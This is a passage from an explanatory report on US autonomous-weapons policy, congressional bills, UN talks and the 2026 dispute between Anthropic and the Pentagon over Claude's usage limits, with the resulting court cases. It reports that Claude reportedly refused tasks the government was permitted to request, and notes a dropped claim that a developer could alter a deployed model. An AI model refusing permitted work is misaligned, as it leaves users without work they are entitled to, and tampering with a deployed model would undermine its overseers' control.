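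The directive is less clear about a drone that can search for targets by itself but whose operators always choose them. It defines an autonomous weapon by what the weapon *can* do and a semi-autonomous one by what it is *intended* to do, so this drone fits both definitions. A weapon with an intended autonomous mode needs senior review even if it also has a semi-autonomous mode, but it doesn't need that review if the Pentagon intends only semi-autonomous use.

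Just Security points to weapons that are semi-autonomous only because policy restricts their use, and Anduril's Altius may be one of them. Such a weapon has not had the approval required for autonomous use, and commanders may not use it autonomously without that approval. But if the autonomous software is already installed, the safeguard depends on commanders following the rule.

### Waivers and oversight

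The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Any of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman may ask for a waiver. The waiver clause doesn't cover the tests or the legal review, which other parts of the directive require, and it sets no expiry date.

Congress has given itself several ways to monitor the process. The Congressional Research Service lists three duties that are already law:

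- The Pentagon must notify Congress of any waiver, under the defence act for fiscal year 2026.
- It must report every year until the end of 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.
- It must tell the defence committees within 30 days about any change to the directive and explain the reasons.

These duties inform Congress but don't let it veto a weapon, and the public learns much less. When campaigners asked how the Pentagon had used the review, it told them in January 2023 that it couldn't comment on specific weapons, Breaking Defense reported. More than three years later, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) found that the Pentagon still disclosed little about how it applied the directive. Outsiders therefore find it hard to judge whether the senior review stops bad weapons, improves them or merely delays good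 ones. Experts interviewed by Breaking Defense thought the 2023 revision made approval easier because it set out what developers had to do.

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. Auditors questioned ten officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's general AI guidelines from 2021, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches staff about the guidelines had filled three of its ten positions.

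The survey suggests that the Pentagon lacks staff for some of the monitoring its policy relies on. But it covered only ten projects, some of them at an early stage. They also included surveillance and decision-support tools, so the survey doesn't show that any weapon missed a step the directive requires.

### The revision that President Trump ordered

In National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed on 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. He gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, and CSIS notes that he also ordered a yearly review to keep the policy up to date with the technology. According to Small Wars Journal's summary, the reviews should ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, and commanders at every level remain personally accountable. The memorandum also covers contracts between the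 government and AI companies.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a revised directive, so the 2023 version was still the latest public version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or adopted a revision without releasing it. If it adopted one, the 30-day rule would require it to tell the defence committees.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, objected a week after Trump signed the memorandum. He warned Defense Secretary Hegseth in a letter (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026) that weaker safeguards or hurried reviews could lead to attacks on American troops, allied forces or civilians in countries that host American bases. After such an incident, the United States could lose its bases or its right to fly over a country.

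Gallego argued that this gives adversaries a reason to cause an incident, for instance by tricking a hastily fielded drone into attacking an ally's convoy. He asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this danger and briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the group developing these weapons had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. He also doubted that 90 days was enough time to study the effects of a new policy.

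Gallego was writing before the revision existed, and an order to update a policy doesn't by itself weaken it. But he had grounds for concern, because the memorandum also calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Supporters of a faster process can reply that soldiers may also be harmed if delays leave them without a defence that already works. Which argument is stronger depends on what the Pentagon removes. Dropping a duplicate form would save time at little risk, but dropping tests against jamming and decoys could make the failures that Gallego describes more likely.

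### New guidance on AI in targeting

Claims in July 2026 that the Pentagon had widened AI's role in targeting probably come from a late-June Bloomberg report, which NDTV also ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Bloomberg had reviewed a new version of the joint targeting doctrine, which describes how the armed forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon approved the new version in April without announcing it. It isn't classified, but the latest public version dates from 2018.

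A new chapter on the future predicts a shift from systems in which humans initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The document also warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight, calls for clear ethical guidelines and keeps commanders responsible for what they attack. It predicts that AI will also help check targets by comparing data from several sources.

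The doctrine therefore prepares for a larger role for AI, but the passages Bloomberg quotes do not authorise any particular system to attack without human approval. An autonomous weapon would still need review under Directive 3000.09.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. This doesn't contradict the new chapter, since the official was describing current practice and the chapter describes a possible future. But the directive doesn't require a human in the loop, so the Pentagon could end this practice for an approved weapon without changing the directive.

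### Bills in Congress

The directive is a policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) would put much of it into law. Coons and Reed are senior Democrats on Senate committees that oversee defence. Their bill would require the Pentagon to "maximize uses of autonomy" where practicable, with continuous and rigorous human oversight.

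Parts of the bill are stricter than the directive. Reviews would begin before prototyping, and approvals would expire after three years. Weapons the directive exempted could also need a review. The bill also covers AI software that isn't a weapon, which could include targeting systems such as Maven.

Other parts are looser. A single under secretary would conduct the reviews, consulting the vice chairman only before fielding, where the directive requires three officials to agree each time. The bill would also exempt a weapon that nobody continuously monitors, on three conditions:

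1. The defense secretary finds after a review that it is safer and more reliable for its purpose than supervised alternatives.
2. The secretary notifies the defence committees.
3. None of the committees objects within 30 days.

This exemption reflects the argument that a machine may sometimes make fewer mistakes than a supervised system. Unlike the directive, it would let Congress stop the weapon.

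The bill would prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, restrict its use for surveillance inside the United States, and forbid autonomous weapons from using lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It sorts weapons into two such levels by whether a malfunction would pose little or no risk to people or a moderate to high risk. These levels describe how dangerous a weapon is but don't specify what a person has to do before it attacks.

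The Senate Armed Services Committee included much of the bill in its draft of the annual defence act for fiscal year 2027, which it finished on 10 June. Arms Control Today reports that the draft would require weapons to let operators intervene, include a fail-safe for manual control and record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect data on failures and near misses.

The draft relies heavily on the Pentagon's operational testing office, although the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the draft, like the directive, doesn't explain what the required human judgment would involve.

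The House Armed Services Committee's version mentions many of the same issues but mostly directs the Pentagon to update its own policy. The two chambers must agree on one text before it can become law, and Arms Control Today considered the fate of the Senate's rules uncertain.

Congress also has to decide whether to authorise a new command for autonomous weapons. The Senate draft proposed one in June, and Hegseth announced his own plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command in September. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Hegseth's command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command must be authorised by law, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate the authority he already has if Congress doesn't act.

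### Legal review of new weapons

International law has no special rules for autonomous weapons, but the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to every attack. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires member states to determine, before they use a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit it in some or all circumstances. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but the Pentagon requires legal reviews under its own policies, including Directive 3000.09.

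This kind of review examines the weapon and its normal use, so it can't guarantee that every attack will be lawful. A drone that reliably tells tanks from tractors in open country might pass, but a commander who sends it into a foggy village, knowing that it confuses the two in poor visibility, could still break the law.

Software makes legal reviews of weapons harder, because an update can change what a weapon recognises after the lawyers have finished. Reviewers also need time to understand the test results. In October 2026 the Pentagon ordered that legal reviews of counter-drone weapons generally take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the necessary information, according to a press release reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*. Officials who refuse a request to use such a weapon must document their reasons.

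Ten days may be enough for lawyers to review a jammer that resembles one they already know, but it would be short for a new weapon that selects its own targets.

### The UN talks and the positions of states

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs. Its 128 member states make decisions by consensus, so one government can block an agreement that all the others support.

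The talks reached a deadline at the convention's review conference in Geneva, which opened on 16 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ: Συμφωνία για νέες συζητήσεις περί αυτόνομων όπλων εντός διετίας* (2026) reports that some formal sessions had been cancelled because Russia objected to the procedure. Delegates then argued over a few words until after 4 a.m. on 21 November.

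Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that states agreed that a group of government experts would develop an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement". The earlier mandate was only to discuss the subject, whereas the experts now have to produce a text. But UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and any state can still block one in 2028.

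The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so opponents of binding rules can't easily block a vote there. In October 2026, 163 states in its disarmament committee, the First Committee, supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument on autonomous weapons. Such a resolution puts political pressure on governments but doesn't oblige them to give up a weapon.

The main parties want different things:

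- The United States doesn't support a ban. In a 2018 paper that the Congressional Research Service cites, it argued that automated functions can strike military targets more accurately and with less danger to civilians. Officials have also said that it may have to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do. It prefers voluntary commitments, such as a 2023 declaration on responsible military AI that 58 states had endorsed by November 2024.
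- Russia and Israel have long maintained in the talks that existing law is sufficient.
- China supported a ban in a 2018 position paper, but defined the weapons so narrowly that few would qualify. They would have to be impossible to stop once started, for example, so a drone with a working off switch would remain legal.
- Ukraine was among the states that backed a binding protocol or were willing to accept one, according to LB.ua, although its army depends more on drones than almost any other.
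- The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest.

The Red Cross's proposal would probably not affect the example FPV drone, since the pilot selects the truck. It would restrict the other example drone, which searches a road for military trucks, perhaps by limiting where and for how long it may search. The proposal would ban a drone that searched for soldiers instead.

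That distinction would be difficult to enforce because inspectors would need access to software and mission records that armies keep secret. This is a serious argument against relying on a treaty alone, but voluntary commitments have the same problem. A treaty could still require armies to keep records and give them a legal reason to refuse weapons that search for and attack people.

If the experts fail, supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the convention, where no opponent has a veto. States did this to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, so a similar agreement on autonomous weapons might initially leave out the countries with the largest programmes.

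## Why did Anthropic and the Pentagon fall out?

Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over a contract term. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic said neither limit affected any current operation. The two sides were arguing about future uses and who should decide on them.

### The 2025 contracts

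Claude has supported US government work on classified networks since June 2024, according to Thubron's *Anthropic says it will sue Pentagon over supply chain risk label*. The Pentagon began using it in March 2025 under a usage policy specific to government customers. That date comes from The Vanguard USA's description of a court petition Anthropic filed in October 2026.

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic described its agreement as a two-year "prototype other transaction agreement". Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* explains that such an agreement is legally binding but lets the Pentagon fund new technology without following all the rules for ordinary contracts.

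More than 400 pages of paperwork from these deals became public in September 2026, after The Intercept sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended applications ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting" and automated decisions. All four agreements also provided for data exchange between the company and the military.

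Many of the documents are heavily redacted, and the purpose they state is too broad to show whether a particular use was allowed. But they show that Anthropic had agreed to help with combat, so the later dispute was not about whether the company would work for an army at war.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, says he was astonished when he read the existing terms. In a podcast interview transcribed in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026), he described "25 pages of restrictions", including bans on using the AI for battlefield management and for defence against a missile attack. He blamed the Biden administration for accepting them, but both the March 2025 start and the July 2025 agreement fall within President Trump's second term. Unless Michael meant an earlier contract, the Trump administration had accepted Anthropic's terms too.

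### The demand for all lawful uses

According to Anthropic's petition, the Pentagon insisted in September 2025 that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". NDTV Profit reports that the two sides were then negotiating how to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Other AI developers also had concerns. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes growing tension in late 2025 between the Pentagon and AI developers over intellectual property and how far the military could use their systems.

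Anthropic says it then agreed to drop every restriction except those on "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the two exceptions in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (February 2026). He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". He objected to surveillance inside the United States but supported lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence.

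The two sides describe Anthropic's terms so differently because of these concessions. Michael is describing the 25 pages of terms he found when he took over the Pentagon's AI work, while Amodei is describing the two exceptions that remained after months of negotiation.

| Use | Terms Michael says he found | Anthropic's later offer | The Pentagon's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield management | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed if lawful |
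| Missile defence | Forbidden | Allowed, unless a fully automatic interceptor counts as a fully autonomous weapon | Allowed if lawful |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Not described | Forbidden | Allowed if lawful |
| Fully autonomous weapons | Not described | Forbidden | Allowed if lawful |

In January 2026 the Pentagon published its AI Acceleration Strategy, according to Live in the Future. By late February, Amodei wrote, the Pentagon was saying it would contract only with AI companies that accepted "any lawful use". It was therefore asking Anthropic for the same concession it expected from competitors.

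### The ultimatum and the designation

The dispute became public while the military was still relying on Claude. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that in mid-February an unnamed official called Anthropic the most "ideological" of the AI developers, but admitted that replacing Claude quickly would be hard because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialised government work. It reports that the capture of Venezuela's president in January caused friction. Anthropic replied that its talks with the Pentagon had concerned only its two limits and not current operations.

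Defense Secretary Hegseth met Amodei on Tuesday 24 February and gave him until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to accept. The Pentagon threatened to respond to a refusal by either invoking the Defense Production Act or designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to Mint's *Pentagon taps Boeing, Lockheed Martin in first step to blacklist Anthropic*. The Act might let the Pentagon force the company to adapt Claude to military needs, while the designation would exclude it from certain defence work. The next day the Pentagon asked Boeing and Lockheed Martin how much they depended on Claude. A senior official said the Pentagon would make Anthropic "pay a price for forcing our hand like this".

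Amodei refused on Thursday. He wrote that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. They are less contradictory than he suggests, because a customer that can't do without a supplier has good reason to worry about that supplier's reliability. But that worry is a better reason to find a second supplier than to bar the first from defence contracts.

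Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic was three days after the meeting, not a week as Michael said on the podcast. Michael also said that the company pulled out on the Thursday, but Anthropic said that day that it was not walking away. According to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026), it did say that the Pentagon's latest wording had made "virtually no progress" on either of its concerns.

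On Friday 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, in a post quoted by Forecast International's *Defense Tech Enters a New Era* (2026). He gave agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation the same day, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's deadline.

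On 4 March, the day Hegseth sent Anthropic formal notices under two different laws, the Financial Times reported that the two sides had reopened negotiations (Hendrix, 2026, *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*). The talks failed, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

Politics and personal hostility probably made a compromise harder. Bloomberg's *Anthropic and the Pentagon Need Real Alignment on AI* (2026) notes that the White House had called the company "woke". A person familiar with the March talks told reporters that the talks failed partly because Trump and other officials had publicly berated Anthropic, Thubron reports. Anthropic added to the hostility with a leaked internal memo in which Amodei wrote that Pentagon officials disliked the company partly because it had not praised Trump. He apologised for the memo, according to a Reuters report relayed by Liberal.gr.

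Emails that a court released at the end of June nevertheless suggest that the disagreement over terms was real. *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (Constantin, 2026) found that in exchanges with Michael, Amodei consistently asked for the same two limits, while the Pentagon asked for all lawful uses. This dispute explains why the Pentagon would end the contract, but it doesn't fully explain why officials also wanted other defence contractors to stop using Claude in their Pentagon work.

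### Relations since March 2026

The Pentagon could not remove Claude immediately, and the military kept using it in the war with Iran. "This is not just Outlook where you could delete it from your desktop," Michael said in an interview quoted in The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*.

A White House meeting in April did not end the dispute. In May, Michael treated Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities, as a separate national security matter for the whole government. By September the Pentagon had moved 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026).

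The courts have split over the designation. A California judge struck down one version in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

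Two days later, just after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities". In Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he also complains that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. Anthropic says it had offered to drop such limits for the Pentagon. Michael may have meant the standard terms that apply when a defence contractor buys Claude, since he went on to say that weapons developers make up the Pentagon's supply chain.

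### Should elected officials or the developer decide?

The Pentagon's basic argument is that military decisions should be under democratic control. Voters can replace a president, Congress can change the law and judges can enforce it, but the public can't vote out the head of an AI company. Even if Anthropic's two limits are wise, another developer may forbid something that soldiers badly need. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions, according to Common Dreams.

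Restrictions from several suppliers could also make operations hard to plan. CDR Salamander, a military blogger who served with the NATO-led force in Kabul, compares them to the conditions that governments placed on their troops in Afghanistan. He gives the example of a district where only 100 of the 2,500 allied soldiers could take part in combat missions. A commander whose AI tools all had different restrictions might face a similar problem.

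Anthropic replies that its limits don't determine what the military does, because the Pentagon is free to use another company's model or build its own. Amodei says the limits "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", and that Anthropic has never objected to a particular operation.

In February 2026, the Pentagon had no frontier model on its classified networks other than Anthropic's. By refusing a use, Anthropic could in effect block it, at least until the Pentagon connected a replacement. This was a serious problem, though the Pentagon had partly caused it by relying on a single supplier. The problem shrank as other models took over the work.

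The democratic argument also depends on how far the law limits the Pentagon. No US statute bans autonomous weapons, and Directive 3000.09 is a policy the Pentagon can rewrite. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the Pentagon would therefore set many of its own limits. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, the legal scholar Tillipman (2026) calls regulation by contract "flexible yet profoundly inadequate". Her criticism applies to both sides' terms, since neither a developer's exceptions nor the Pentagon's broad clause can replace rules made by Congress.

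### Could a supplier's limits fail a commander?

Michael says he asked Anthropic's negotiators what would happen if a Chinese hypersonic missile were two minutes away and the military needed AI to shoot it down. He says they told him to call them and they would work it out. He also says that Anthropic later denied this, but that 20 people in the room heard it.

No commander could wait for a company's approval in those two minutes. Defence officials argue more generally that asking a supplier to approve individual uses is impractical. If Anthropic's negotiators did answer this way, the Pentagon had good reason to demand clearer terms.

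But the example supports an exception for missile defence better than it supports removing both limits. Directive 3000.09 already exempts certain supervised defensive weapons from senior review, and a contract could have used similar wording. It is also unclear what Claude would add to an interception, because air-defence systems such as Patriot already track and classify incoming missiles with their own software.

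There is better evidence for another danger, that a model trained to refuse some requests may also refuse tasks the contract allows. For example, it might refuse to tell an intelligence officer which building a missile crew is using because the question resembles a request for help with violence. The appeals court cited cases in which Claude had reportedly refused tasks the government requested, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic later resolved those problems. Michael similarly complains that the company's policy preferences are "baked into the model".

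Changing the contract alone would not prevent such refusals. eWeek's *Pentagon and Anthropic at Odds Over Military AI Applications* reports that Anthropic's staff would have to modify the model for some military uses. The Pentagon might therefore have needed Anthropic not only to permit uses it opposed but also to adapt Claude for them. This weakens Michael's comparison with Boeing, which doesn't tell the Pentagon where to fly the planes it buys.

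Michael has also claimed that Anthropic's preferences would leave soldiers with "ineffective weapons, ineffective body armor". He gave no example in the interview, and neither of the two remaining limits is obviously connected to body armour.

Less evidence supports the fear that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the government abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate the military version after deployment, although the court considered it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Amodei had promised to keep Claude available during a transition, and the military continued to use it in combat after the talks collapsed.

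### Who should judge whether a model is reliable enough?

Anthropic doesn't oppose fully autonomous weapons on principle. Amodei wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's frontier models are not reliable enough to power them. Tests in simulated wars give some support to his concern. He also said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve reliability, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

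The Pentagon can answer that it is better placed than Anthropic to judge. It already has tests and senior reviews for such weapons. If Claude is too unreliable to select targets, it should fail those tests, and a contractual ban would be unnecessary. The Pentagon also knows about threats that it can't disclose to a supplier. It might reasonably accept a weapon that makes some mistakes if more people would die without it.

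However, the Pentagon can waive the senior review, and its testing office faces large proposed cuts. Buyers may also misunderstand what software can do, as some Central Command staff did when they expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. A developer that has studied its model's failures may reasonably refuse to let anyone rely on it for a task it can't do safely.

The reliability argument can justify a restriction only while the models are unreliable. A contract could have ended the restriction once a model passed agreed tests. The two sides would still have had to agree on the tests, but that dispute would have been narrower than one over all lawful uses.

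### Does the law lag behind surveillance technology?

Anthropic's argument about surveillance is different, because Claude could do surveillance well. Amodei pointed out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. For example, one company might sell records of where a phone spends each night, another the websites its owner visits, and a third a list of people who attended a protest. An analyst would need a long time to connect one person's records, but AI could do it for millions of people.

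Under the Pentagon's terms, Claude could do this surveillance wherever the law allows it. Amodei argued that it is legal only because legislators haven't caught up with the technology. He notes that members of both parties in Congress have opposed these data purchases.

One objection is that Congress, rather than Anthropic, should close the gap in the law. If Anthropic refuses a lawful use because it thinks the law is outdated, it puts its own judgement above that of elected legislators. A company with different politics could use the same argument to refuse work on border security or arms control.

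A company can refuse to take part in surveillance without prohibiting it, and the law that lets an agency buy data does not oblige a software company to analyse it. If every capable developer imposed the same limit, however, the companies together could block something that Congress had chosen to allow.

Anthropic's restriction on mass surveillance is also hard to apply. Amodei supports lawful counterintelligence, but a search for one foreign spy might begin with the travel records of a million Americans. The Pentagon could reasonably ask when such a search becomes mass surveillance, and who would decide if it and Anthropic disagreed.

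### May a seller refuse the terms?

Companies ordinarily choose what they sell and on what conditions. Anthropic made its limits known, and Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose suppliers that better suited its plans. He wrote that Anthropic's contracts had never included the two excluded uses, so in the company's view the Pentagon wanted to change the deal.

A defence supplier has wider responsibilities than an ordinary shop, because soldiers who have built their work around a product can't replace it quickly. In November, Michael said that Anthropic's limits also affect other companies, because a weapons maker that depends on Claude may be unable to do what the Pentagon hired it to do. That gives the Pentagon a legitimate reason to find out which contractors rely on Claude and for what.

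It is less clear why the Pentagon needed to exclude Claude from all its contractors' work. A contractor could use Claude to check invoices and a different model to design a missile. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include several large American technology companies, warned that using emergency powers in a purchasing dispute would create uncertainty and make it harder for the government to get the best products. The Pentagon is free to stop buying from Anthropic, but the company's right to refuse a sale means little if the government also punishes it for refusing.

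### Why would the Pentagon want a right it did not plan to use?

Parnell dismissed the claims about what the Pentagon wanted as a "fake" narrative "peddled by leftists in the media". In June another official said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. If the Pentagon had no plans for either use that Anthropic excluded, it might seem to lose nothing by accepting the company's limits.

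The Pentagon had several possible reasons to refuse anyway:

- The boundaries are unclear. An automatic interceptor may count as a fully autonomous weapon, and a lawful search for spies may look like mass surveillance. A commander could hesitate over a permitted use because lawyers disagree about the contract.
- Its needs may change. The new joint targeting doctrine anticipates this, and Amodei himself accepts that fully autonomous weapons could become critical.
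- Other suppliers would notice. If one company obtained two exceptions, competitors could ask for their own.

These are respectable reasons, but they also show that the clause mattered. A buyer that wants to keep an option open for future wars might use it, so Anthropic had reason to take that possibility seriously even if officials were sincere about their current plans. Clearer definitions and a yearly review of the two limits could have addressed much of the first two concerns, but they would not have resolved the third, because the Pentagon objected to developers setting limits at all.

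### Why would Anthropic accept other military work?

Amodei called partially autonomous weapons, "like those used today in Ukraine", vital to the defence of democracy. He also listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's military uses. Anthropic therefore accepts that its model may be used in killing, but it wants a person to remain involved in selecting and attacking targets until the technology improves.

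This position is consistent, because a person who reviews a target may notice a mistake the software missed. It also lets Anthropic help an army it wants to win.

Critics think it leaves out the uses that matter most. Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies the military use of AI, told Biddle that Anthropic and OpenAI maintained "firm red lines" long after signing contracts to build "autonomous systems" for the military. She thinks the papers cast doubt on the limits the companies say they have set. But "autonomous systems" could include software unrelated to weapons, so the phrase doesn't prove that Anthropic broke its own rule.

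A stronger criticism is that Anthropic's restriction on fully autonomous weapons doesn't apply to a targeting system if an officer approves the model's recommendations, even after only 20 seconds and with little chance to check them. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Claude had been used in the strike on the Iranian school, he said he didn't know. A company that can't see how the military uses its model can't check how carefully people review the model's answers, and it might not be able to tell whether the military is respecting the two limits.

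### Who supported each side

Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, told the Pentagon not to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk because doing so would damage relations with the technology industry, according to The New York Times' *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). He said that OpenAI also opposed the use of its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or with autonomous weapons. But he was negotiating OpenAI's own contract with the Pentagon at the time, and the company stood to gain if Anthropic lost its place. Microsoft, Google and Amazon said they would continue to offer Claude to customers for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

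The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported Anthropic in the California case with its *Amicus curiae brief in support of plaintiffs motion for summary judgment* (2026). Techdirt's *Anthropic’s Statement To The ‘Department Of War’ Reads Like A Hostage Note* (2026) accused the administration of trying to destroy a company for having "modest ethical guidelines", but also criticized the tone of Anthropic's public response.

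The Pentagon's supporters included people with military experience. CDR Salamander concluded that the armed forces could not operate within Anthropic's limits and that officials therefore had no choice. But his article relies mainly on Michael's account and doesn't examine the narrower terms that Anthropic says it offered. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a ‘Supply Chain Risk’* (Eastman, 2026), published on the conservative legal site Legal Insurrection, presented the September ruling as confirming that the Pentagon need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

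A think tank aligned with Trump also supported the Pentagon in court, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the threats that frontier models pose to the world (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Those warnings are a reason to control the technology strictly, but they don't settle whether the government, the developer or both should control it.

A bill by the Democratic senators Coons and Reed would write some limits on both domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, without giving developers a veto. If Congress passed such limits, an "all lawful uses" clause would not cover uses that broke them, and the Pentagon could not avoid them by changing suppliers.

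## What have the courts decided?

Two federal courts have ruled on the Pentagon's decision to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, with different results. In August 2026 a judge in San Francisco struck down one version of the designation. A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld another version, based on a different law. So the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but it can't make those contractors give up Claude altogether. Most civilian agencies are barred from carrying out President Trump's order to stop using Claude.

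### Two designations under two laws

The two notices Anthropic received on 4 March are based on different statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those for intelligence or commanding troops. Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers supply chain risks in government purchasing more generally.

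The 2018 law sends disputes over section 4713 exclusions to the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, which an excluded supplier has 60 days to petition (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation in a federal trial court in San Francisco. There it also challenged two orders announced on 27 February, Trump's order to federal agencies and Hegseth's order barring companies that do business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

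| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" information technology products |
| What the secretary has to find | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
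| Where Anthropic sued | San Francisco | Washington |

Neither definition explicitly requires the supplier to intend harm. Section 3252 comes closer because it refers to "an adversary", which is by definition hostile. According to Lawfare, Congress passed it after a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to get malware into the Pentagon's classified networks. The 2018 law uses "any person" instead of "an adversary" and "manipulate" instead of "subvert". Much of the disagreement between the courts is about how much those changes matter.

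### The San Francisco rulings

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that blocked Trump's and Hegseth's announcements and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. She wrote in the *Anthropic vs. DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* that Trump's order would stop even the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design a website, and that Hegseth's would bar a company from defence work for using Claude in a customer service chatbot. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and it could still switch suppliers by lawful means.

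Lin issued the final decision on 27 August, after the government had submitted its evidence. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Emil Michael. Michael wrote it while negotiating with Anthropic, one business day after Hegseth had announced the outcome.

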